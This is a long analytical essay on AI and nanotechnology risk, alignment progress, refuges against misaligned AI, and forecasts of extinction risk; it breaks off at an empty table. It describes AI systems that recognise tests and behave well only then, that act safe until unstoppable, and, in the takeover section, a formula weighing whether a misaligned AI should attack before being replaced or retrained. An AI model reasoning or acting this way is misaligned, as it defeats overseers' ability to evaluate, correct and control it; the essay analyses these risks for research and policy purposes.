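He then asked whether each technology would help people deal with the other. A Friendly AI would help greatly with nanotechnology, as with almost any other problem. He could not see how nanotechnology would make a Friendly AI easier to build. Its enormously powerful computers would let people build an AI with less understanding of what they were doing. He therefore preferred to face AI first. If people succeeded, the AI would help them with nanotechnology, but if they faced nanotechnology first and survived, they would still have to face AI without such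 help.

The argument is easier to test in symbols. Let a be the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity if it comes first, and n the same chance for nanotechnology. Let n′ be the risk from nanotechnology when a Friendly AI is there to help, and a′ the risk from AI once nanotechnology has made computers much more powerful. The chance of surviving both is then

AI first: (1 − a)(1 − n′)
Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − a′)

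Yudkowsky claimed that n′ is smaller than n and that a′ is at least as large as a. If both claims are true, AI should come first, even if it is much more dangerous than nanotechnology. With invented figures of 30% for a and a′, 20% for n and 2% for n′, the chance of survival is 69% with AI first and 56% with nanotechnology first.

### Is defence harder than attack?

Freitas was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about defence. He argued that defenders could build their machines in advance, that these machines would not have to copy themselves while they fought, and that destroying a complicated machine would take less effort than building it. But the last advantage helps the defenders only while the attacking machines are still multiplying. Once those machines start killing, they are the ones doing the destroying, so it helps the attackers instead. Freitas accepted that only the advantage of building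 in advance would then remain fully effective.

The preparation he had in mind is enormous. To clear grey dust from the air, he would launch 88,000 tonnes of tiny net-carrying machines from a million sites around the world, and each sweep of the atmosphere would take a day. To protect living things, he would have 10²¹ machines inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post, pointed out the mismatch between defenders that could inspect every cell on the planet and attackers that could not even use energy as efficiently as green plants.

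That criticism is fair, and it supports Yudkowsky. Freitas showed that a civilisation with mature nanotechnology and a worldwide patrol could probably stop a crude attack, but not that the patrol would exist before the first attacker. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas wrote with Ralph Merkle in 2004, says that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort. It opposes a ban on research, arguing that the ban would fail and mostly hold back responsible people working on defences. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, objected that such a shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

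Yudkowsky's own examples also show that defence can catch up, as when vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. The danger is in the years before the defence is ready, and an AI that shortened that period would be valuable even if defence is not always harder than attack.

### Could nanotechnology help to make AI safe?

Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would not help with Friendly AI is harder to reconcile with the rest of his work. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that one route to safe AI might start with a computer copy of the brain of a person whose motives are known. The 2008 chapter says that the most probable way to scan a brain in enough detail is with advanced nanotechnology. If both statements are right, nanotechnology might make a safer route to superhuman intelligence possible.

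He answered that copying a brain would take too long. Anyone with computers powerful enough to run a copied brain would have more than enough power to build an AI, and somebody would do so before the copy was ready. This seems right if nobody restrains AI research in the meantime. His view that any increase in computing power is bad for safety needs more revision, because alignment research on neural networks also needs a lot of computing power. An increase may well still be harmful on balance, since it also helps people make AI more capable.

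### Whose AI, and how soon?

The weakest step in the argument is from AI to Friendly AI. A misaligned AI would not defend anyone against nanotechnology, and might use it. An AI aligned with only one government might help that government build nanotechnological weapons, in which case n′ would be larger than n.

The argument also does not show that people should hurry to build AI. Hurrying brings the danger from AI forward and leaves less time to make AI safe. In the example above, building AI first is better as long as rushing does not raise the risk from AI from 30% to more than 43%. If nanotechnology is much less dangerous, with n at 2% and n′ at 0.2%, the limit falls to about 31%, so almost any extra haste would be a mistake. The argument therefore gives people who share Smalley's doubts little reason to race. It supports research on making AI safe, which lowers a, much more strongly than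 research on making AI powerful.

AI does not arrive all at once, which complicates Yudkowsky's comparison of two inventions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. That progress would include new weapons, including engineered diseases, drone swarms and nanotechnology. In the paper's thought experiment, the twentieth century happens ten times faster, so about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and people have a tenth of the time to decide what to do about it.

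Aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, according to Forethought, but others will come first. That leaves a period when AI can design weapons but people can't yet trust it to defend them. If that period lasted three years and research ran at ten times its usual speed, the world would get 30 years' worth of new weapons without Friendly AI to defend against them. Engineered diseases would probably come first, because biologists already have the laboratories to make them. Forethought expects research to speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and a factory that builds things atom by atom would surely need many such experiments.

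### What happened

The guess in the Foresight post was that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that, and at least the order was right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. They found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours by November 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, although the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3.

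AI is weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, AI may already be about doubling the speed of AI research at Anthropic. That estimate is hard to check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He still considered a runaway acceleration far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

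In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI thinking a million times faster than people, which might get from solving protein folding to working nanotechnology in about a week by ordering proteins from laboratories by post. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, but six years later nobody has a nanofactory. This suggests that knowing how proteins fold was not the main obstacle, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and nobody has set a superintelligence to the task.

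AI has come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky hoped, though nobody arranged this and Friendly AI does not yet exist. The order he recommended is already fairly secure, so his argument no longer gives anyone a reason to speed up AI. It remains uncertain whether people can make AI safe before it becomes powerful enough to build nanotechnology itself.

### Whether alignment research is making progress

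Recent evidence on oversight is discouraging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that "Alignment is not solved". Developers can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they monitor what the systems do, often with another AI. The institute has been testing the properties that make this monitoring possible, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of them are weakening, some faster than they expected.

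Progress has also become harder to measure. In work summarised in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake. A model that detects a test of its behaviour may behave well for that reason alone, so a good score is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

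Pessimists can point to Yudkowsky's chapter as a forecast. He feared that researchers would develop powerful, mature AI techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without starting again, and he named neural networks as a method whose decisions people can't follow. Today's leading systems are neural networks. He wanted a design that provably kept its goals while it rewrote itself, and nobody knows how to prove anything like that about neural networks.

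Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that language models already understood a good deal about what people want, and that fairly modest training had made them much better at following instructions. He also argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people might be able to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope added in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can inspect and change every part of a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human brain.

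The two sides disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on models whose answers people can't check. Leike's hope depends on checking an answer staying easier than producing one, and models that recognise when they are being tested are a direct problem for it. But the same findings show that researchers can now answer questions about alignment by experiment. When Yudkowsky was drafting his chapter in 2006, he could find almost no technical work on the subject. Now a government institute can test a new model before release and report that oversight is getting worse.

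A field like that can make good use of money and talent, so alignment research is tractable in the sense that matters to a donor. But it may still progress too slowly, because the systems researchers have to make safe are changing faster than their methods. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks.

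### Slowing AI down

If safety research can't go fast enough, the alternative is to slow AI development. Yudkowsky thought this would be much harder than funding research, since it would need worldwide political change. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it.

The most advanced AI now needs vast data centres and chips that only a few companies can make, so far fewer people would have to cooperate to slow it down than he supposed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. The same month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed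 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Yudkowsky's ordering argument gives one reason not to delay Friendly AI, since nanotechnology might arrive first. With no nanofactory in sight, that risk looks small for the next few years, and a slowdown in AI would probably delay nanotechnology too. Other dangers would continue in the meantime. Suppose nuclear war, disease and everything else apart from AI carry a 0.05% chance of extinction each year, and AI carries a 30% chance whenever it comes (both figures are invented). A year's delay would then improve humanity's chances if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.035 percentage points. A year of serious alignment work could plausibly do that, but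 a year in which laboratories only stockpiled computing power for a faster start might not.

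## Whether any refuge helps against a misaligned AI

If neither safety research nor a slowdown works in time, people might still hope to survive a misaligned AI by living somewhere it can't reach. At SpaceX's rocket factory in 2012, Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, why he wanted to settle Mars. By most accounts, Hassabis answered that AI would follow people there.

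The accounts differ on whether Musk had already thought of AI. He had in Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article, which Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) summarises, and he wanted a "bolt-hole" off the Earth in case AI turned on people. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract in Time from Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk spoke of world war, asteroids and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. Isaacson's version does not mention AI travelling to Mars.

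The New York Times restored that line in December 2023. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, Musk hoped to escape "overpopulation and other dangers on Earth", and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't come too.

All these versions appeared years after the event. The earliest evidence of what Musk took from the conversation is a talk he gave in October 2014. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that he called Mars a poor escape from hostile AI because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space. So he had accepted Hassabis's point within about two years, but he has wavered since. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk*, another report on the Vanity Fair article, says he suggested that AI might not follow after all. In 2023 Isaacson heard him wonder how long people had to build a Martian colony before AI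 destroyed civilisation on Earth.

Musk could be right that some AI disasters would stay on Earth. Whether a refuge is any use depends on which ones.

### A threat that keeps looking

A refuge survives soot and viruses by being isolated and having enough supplies to outlast the danger. But a capable AI could deliberately search for the refuge, wait for it to run out of food, or travel to it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a blind disaster gets into nine refuges out of ten, each independently of the others. Suppose also that a hostile AI has a 20% chance each year of finding any refuge that is still hidden. The chance that at least one of N refuges is still hidden after t years is then

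1 − (1 − 0.8^t)^N.

| Threat | One refuge survives | At least one of twenty survives |
|---|---|---|
| Blind disaster | 10% | 88% |
| Searching AI, after 10 years | 11% | 90% |
| Searching AI, after 20 years | 1% | 21% |
| Searching AI, after 30 years | 0.1% | 2% |

After ten years the AI has done about as much damage as the blind disaster, but it keeps searching for the remaining refuges. Doubling the number of refuges would keep the last of them hidden for only about three more years. In practice, their chances of being found would not be independent, because an AI that found one refuge could learn from it how to find the rest.

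The AI might find a purpose-built refuge without searching the ground, because builders order pumps and filters, architects keep drawings on computers, and workers tell their families where they have been. A refuge that made its own food would also warm the rock or water around it, which could reveal its location. A city on Mars would be impossible to hide. A family in an old cellar might stay hidden for longer than people in a purpose-built refuge. Uncontacted peoples have left no purchase records, although satellites can see their clearings.

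Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why such an AI might be hard to escape. He argues that fast thinking is of limited use to an AI that has to act through people, so it would look for the shortest route to "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools that let it act in the world about as fast as it thinks. His example is an AI that orders proteins by post and has nanotechnology within a week. Any other fast way of building machines that build more machines would also work. After that, events would move at the AI's pace. If it thought a million times faster than people, it would have the equivalent of ten million years of human thinking time to find a bunker stocked with ten years of food before the supplies ran out.

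Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would beat them but not how, just as a weak chess player can predict losing to a strong program but not the moves it will play. They also argue that it would have a reason to remove people who pose no direct threat, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it. A hundred people in a mine could not do that, but their descendants might. Finding them would also be cheap, since a $100 billion search would cost about a thousandth of the world's current annual output, and an AI with its own industry could have far more to spend.

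This argument is strong if the AI already controls factories, robots and power stations, but much weaker if it does not yet control them.

### Five kinds of AI catastrophe

Turchin has written about submarines and islands as refuges, and Denkenberger about isolated shelters and emergency food. Their paper *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts AI disasters by how powerful the AI is and whose decisions cause them. The weakest systems are narrow AIs, which are good at one kind of task. A "young" AI is slightly more capable than people and can improve itself, but its makers may still have it confined, or it may be hiding on the internet. A "mature" AI has taken over the Earth.

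They count several dozen ways for AI to cause extinction or end civilisation. The most important questions for someone planning a refuge are whether the AI could still hunt for survivors after its first attack, and what the survivors would find when they came out.

| Catastrophe | Could the AI still search a year later? | What survivors would come out to |
|---|---|---|
| The AI starts a war or releases a disease, then fails | No | Ruins or infection |
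| The AI still needs human industry | Perhaps, with human help | A working economy that the AI influences |
| The AI controls its own industry | Yes | A world that the AI runs |
| The AI is indifferent to people and alters the planet | Yes, but it might not bother | A planet where nobody can live |
| An AI or its owners rule permanently | Yes | A dictatorship |

#### An AI that starts a disaster and then fails

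Refuges help most when an AI causes a disease or a war rather than attacking them itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a narrow AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a young AI that causes a catastrophe to escape from its makers. They also describe a computer virus, able to trick people into installing it, that takes over military robots around the world. They think it could cause extinction if it turned billions of sophisticated robots against people. But the robots would eventually stop with nobody to repair or recharge them, so a well-hidden shelter could outlast them.

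An AI could also fail by destroying what it depends on. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. An AI that killed most power-station workers before it had robots to replace them would soon lose power. A very capable AI would foresee this, so the mistake is more likely from an AI with large gaps in its abilities, or one that obeyed somebody who wanted everyone dead.

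The sealed tents and food stores described in earlier sections would therefore need little change to be useful against some AI disasters. The main change would be to keep their doors, fans and reactors off every network, because an attacker could otherwise switch off the air supply without getting inside.

#### An AI that still needs human industry

An AI without robots of its own would have a reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a fictional story in which an AI called Sable spreads a disease that gives people cancer. The survivors hand over more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments, and Sable keeps enough of them working to run the economy until machines can do it. The story is a plausible account of how an AI could kill very many people while still depending on the rest.

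A refuge is a bad idea while a misaligned AI still depends on human workers. People have some power over the AI while they can cut off the electricity or close the chip factories, and they would give up that power by sealing themselves in a mine for ten years. By the time they came out, robots might be able to do the work the AI had needed people for.

A government could help by sheltering a small group of people where an AI could not message, bribe or blackmail them, and giving them the authority and equipment to shut down data centres by force. They would need hand-carried instructions and a way to check that reports from outside were genuine. Such a group would make a catastrophe less likely to become global, whereas an ordinary refuge only helps people survive one that already has.

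#### An AI that controls its own industry

Beckstead classed runaway AI as an overkill disaster, and he seems right about this kind of AI. An AI with anything like Freitas's cell-inspecting patrol could easily find a hundred people in a mine.

The remaining hope is that the AI would choose to leave people alone. According to Isaacson, when Musk founded his AI company xAI in 2023, he hoped that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would want to preserve humanity as an interesting part of it. He gave a more practical reason in an interview published by the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026 and partly translated by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). He argued that nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is, while people cope well with conditions on Earth, so people should remain as a last safeguard for digital intelligence.

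An AI that agreed with either argument would spare people whether or not they were in a bunker. If it was determined to kill everyone, the bunker would probably fail. A refuge makes a difference only if the AI wants people gone but not enough to look for them. That could happen if, for instance, it had more urgent uses for its machines in the first few years, but that possibility is a weak reason to build a refuge.

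#### An AI that alters the planet

An AI indifferent to people could kill them with waste heat. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to keep building power plants and computers until heat limits it, by which point the oceans could be boiling.

People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. On Freitas's figures, 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat would warm the planet by 4°C, and

2 × 10¹³ W × 2⁹ ≈ 10¹⁶ W,

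so energy use would have to double nine times. Four or five more doublings would be enough to bring the surface close to the boiling point of water eventually, though the oceans would take decades to heat up. If the AI's industry doubled every year, it would pass the first of these points in nine years and the second in about fourteen. A refuge with ten years of food would open its doors while conditions outside were getting rapidly worse.

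The occupants of a deep refuge might not feel the heat, because it would take roughly 30,000 years to travel through a kilometre of rock. But they could never come out or draw air or water from the surface, so their refuge would have to be as self-sufficient as a city on Mars.

Mars would be the better place in this scenario, at least at first. An AI that paid no attention to people would have no special reason to go there, and heat on Earth would not affect Mars. But the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with an unlimited use for energy would eventually build collectors in space. Once it used all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, 31 more doublings would take it to the Sun's entire output. At one doubling a year, that would take about three decades and leave Mars dark. Settlers would be permanently safe only if the AI's goals needed a limited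 amount of energy or if something stopped it.

Turchin and Denkenberger think a mature AI could halt because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem with its own goals, though they consider this improbable. People who had survived in a self-sustaining refuge could then reclaim the Solar System. A halt would be dangerous if the AI were friendly, because people who had relied on it for generations might not know how to grow food. In that case, a few villages that had kept up the old skills would be more useful than a bunker.

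#### Permanent rule

A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever might kill very few people and still be an existential catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger include a category for AI aligned with malevolent people, but limit their study to disasters that end in extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, when soldiers changed sides or when a foreign army invaded. An AI does not grow old, and machines that do the work of soldiers and police might never change sides. People in a refuge might therefore wait forever for the AI's rule to end.

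Moving away sounds more promising, and Thiel thinks this was once part of the appeal of Mars. In June 2025 he described Mars as a political project, a place to build an alternative. He said Musk lost faith in that idea in 2024, when he came to believe that the US government and "woke AI" would follow settlers there. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn't Understand His Own Robot Revolution* quotes Thiel recalling that Musk said, "There's nowhere to go." UnHerd (2025) links this change to Thiel's version of the talk with Hassabis, who tells Musk that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars". This is Thiel's account of Musk's beliefs, and Musk still defends the Mars plan in public. But the worry is reasonable for any colony that needs cargo from Earth, since whoever controls the cargo can set conditions.

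### The colony's own machines

On 25 July 2026 Musk replied to a critic on X, his social network, who had suggested that he overlooked this problem. *Musk on Mars* (2026), by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, quotes him as saying that "dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars". He argued that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk. Basenor applies this argument to rogue AI as well as to pandemics, arguing that anything from Earth would face the same long trip and the same wait between departures.

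Distance can protect a Mars colony from germs, which have to travel with people, but not from software, which can arrive by radio in 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. If an AI's files came to a terabyte and the link carried 100 megabits a second (both figures are hypothetical), the transfer would take less than a day. The AI could do harm only if the settlers ran it. But they would probably rely on software updates from Earth for their air, power and medical equipment, and they might not be able to tell a sabotaged update from a genuine one.

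They would also have AI of their own, since a city of a million people could do without supplies from Earth only if machines did most of the work. Isaacson writes that Musk's companies are trying to build robots that can work in factories and on the surface of Mars. Seetharaman and Stempel (2026) report in *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* that xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026. They also report that SpaceX's board has approved an award to Musk of 200 million shares with extra votes, on the condition that the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and founds a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. The same company would have a strong interest in both the city and the AI that ran it.

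Musk may not want to leave AI behind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth. If that superintelligence were misaligned, SpaceX would be taking to Mars the danger that Hassabis warned about.

Settlers could try to use older, simpler software and refuse all updates, but they would then need many more people and take much longer to become independent of supplies from Earth. A bunker has an advantage here because a hundred people living on stored food need only a few pumps, fans and lamps, which engineers were building long before there were computers.

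### Would a takeover fail?

The strongest argument for refuges against AI is that an AI may try to take over before it is strong enough to succeed. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to be greatest between the first self-improving AI and the point when one AI, or a group of them, gains power over the whole world. Many of their scenarios fall in or before this period, when the AI might not yet be able to search everywhere. However, listing many partial disasters does not show that they are likely, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the probabilities to future work.

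Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that an AI has reason to act safe until nobody can stop it, which is a serious objection. If they are right, there would be few failed takeover attempts and possibly one that succeeds.

But waiting is risky for the AI too, because its makers might replace it with a newer model or change its goals by retraining it. Let p₁ be the chance that a takeover succeeds now, p₂ the chance that it succeeds later, and r the chance that the makers replace or retrain the AI in the meantime. An AI that cares only about taking over should act now if

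p₁ > (1 − r) × p₂.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of succeeding if it acts now (p₁), a 90% chance if it survives to act later (p₂), and an 80% chance of being replaced before then (r). Waiting gives it an 18% chance of success overall, so it does slightly better by acting at once, even though it would fail four times in five. AI companies replace their models often, which makes early attempts more plausible than if each model stayed in use for decades. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

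Early attempts by a misaligned AI add only modestly to the case for refuges. Most would probably fail quickly and kill few people or none, just as most computer attacks do limited damage. Others might kill millions and still leave billions alive. Humanity's survival would depend on a refuge only if an AI killed nearly everyone, most plausibly by releasing an engineered disease, and its attempt then failed. Beckstead thought a refuge's occupants might be the only survivors in much the same narrow group of disasters. AI makes this group somewhat larger by adding another possible source of the disease.

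Survivors of a failed AI takeover would face a danger that survivors of an ordinary plague would not, because copies of the AI might remain on computers in many cities. Hungry people who found a data centre they could restart would be tempted to ask the AI for help. The occupants of a refuge would need to know which machines to leave off or destroy, and to teach this to children who had never seen a computer. Otherwise, humanity could recover over several centuries and then make the same mistake again. A society that remembered the disaster might at least be more careful about AI than people are now.

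### Archives on the Moon and Mars

In the Tablet interview, Musk made the more modest proposal of storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site, reports that he named losing control of AI as one of three threats and warned that the destruction of modern civilisation could set technology back by centuries. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that the other two were natural disasters and a world war.

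An archive on the Moon would cost a tiny fraction of what a colony would, because it would not need air, food or a population able to reproduce. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, no one would be left to use the archive, and the AI would already have the knowledge in it. Survivors of a partial disaster could use that knowledge, but by the time they could build a rocket to fetch it, they would have rediscovered most of it.

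A transmitter beside the archive would partly solve this problem, because survivors could listen with a radio long before they could fly there. It would have to keep working unattended for decades or centuries, and survivors would have to know about the broadcast and understand its language. The broadcast would be most valuable if an AI had deleted or falsified digital records everywhere on Earth. Printed manuals kept in a few thousand towns would also protect against that, and survivors could reach them on foot.

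## Comparing the value of a refuge with that of AI safety research

A refuge at Jebari's price of $2 billion, or an AI safety programme of the same size, needs a better justification than a few thousand printed manuals, which would cost so little that hardly anyone would demand a forecast before paying for them. The value of either project depends on how likely the disaster it addresses is and how much of that risk the money would remove. Informed people's estimates of both differ by factors of ten or more.

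### How likely each disaster is

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes filled in an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median guesses in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) but advised readers not to rely on them much. The medians may be too high because they exclude blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judged the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to be 10%. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this figure is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe.

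In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. For about four months, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and Hadshar breaks the forecasts down by threat. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a few hundred survivors in a refuge would still have counted as extinction.

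The table also includes one person's figures, from the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years and include permanent collapse, while the others run to 2100.

| Source | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war | Nanotechnology | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 19% |
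| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | – | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | – | 0.55% | – | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | – | 1% |
| Forum writer | 50% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | – |

In a 2008 forecast, nanotechnological weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction, at 5% each. Few later forecasts estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately, and since no one seems close to building a nanofactory, 5% now looks much too high for this century.

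Ord and the superforecasters disagree most about disease, where his figure is 330 times theirs. The superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen had a 0.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, but that only about one such pandemic in 80 would kill nearly everyone. This part of their forecast deserves less weight than the rest because the institute asked about engineered pathogens only once, in a questionnaire after the tournament. It had left them out of the tournament itself because its funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

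The superforecasters' 1% estimate for all causes is about twice the sum of their median estimates for the separate threats. Medians need not add up, so the gap may mean nothing, but some of it could reflect the unforeseen disasters that Jebari wanted refuges for.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. In the fast scenario, the estimated chance of such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of the danger to AI. The slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, already looks out of date after METR's results.

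The risk from disease is higher in other recent forecasts. Shulman and Thornley multiplied two 2025 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus: a 33% chance that the population falls by a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 23% chance that, if that happens, an engineered pathogen is the cause. The result is 7.6%, more than nine times the superforecasters' figure for a similar event.

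### Why experts and superforecasters differ

The answers behind the medians varied enormously. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90% of the tournament's answers on extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

More discussion did little to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 experiment with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

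The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. They were also readier to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. They nearly agreed on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

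They also disagreed about whether killing every last person would stay difficult for an advanced AI. If the sceptics are right that it would, we should expect plenty of scattered survivors even without a special refuge against AI, whereas if the worried group is right, we should expect the AI to find the refuge.

Results since 2022 have been closer to the experts' forecasts of the speed of AI progress than to the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy was not clearly related to beliefs about extinction. Still, when Hadshar's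 colleagues asked superforecasters in a follow-up survey to assume human-level AI by 2070, those who answered raised their figure for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, so their own reasoning implies a higher risk if they were wrong about speed.

The experts' forecasts have problems too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both sides looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

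The wording of a question can affect estimates of risk more than the evidence does. When the institute asked members of the public for odds rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Trained forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but the difference between 3% and 5% is still too small to read much into.

### Resilient foods against AI safety

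Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AI safety research with another way of surviving a disaster. They considered spending up to about $100 million on plans and research for foods that need little or no sunlight. Their model draws each uncertain input at random from a range and repeats this up to 32,000 times to produce a spread of results. The model has two versions, one based on a survey of researchers and the other on Sandberg's judgement.

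| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential that such a war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the preparations would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |

The benefit of the food programme against nuclear war is the product of the four rows. The model adds a similar product for smaller shocks that destroy about a tenth of the world's harvest.

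For AI, the average inputs imply a risk of about 5%. The model assumes that 500 safety researchers will be at work when dangerous AI arrives, that a career costs $6 million, and that doubling the work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006% per researcher. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher achieves 1.4 times that average, and also attracts others, which multiplies the effect by 2.3. One more researcher therefore removes about 0.019% of the AI risk, or one part in 5,000.

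In the model, food is the better choice at every level of spending. Each ratio shows how many times more good a dollar does when spent on food, and the percentage is the modelled probability that food is better.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
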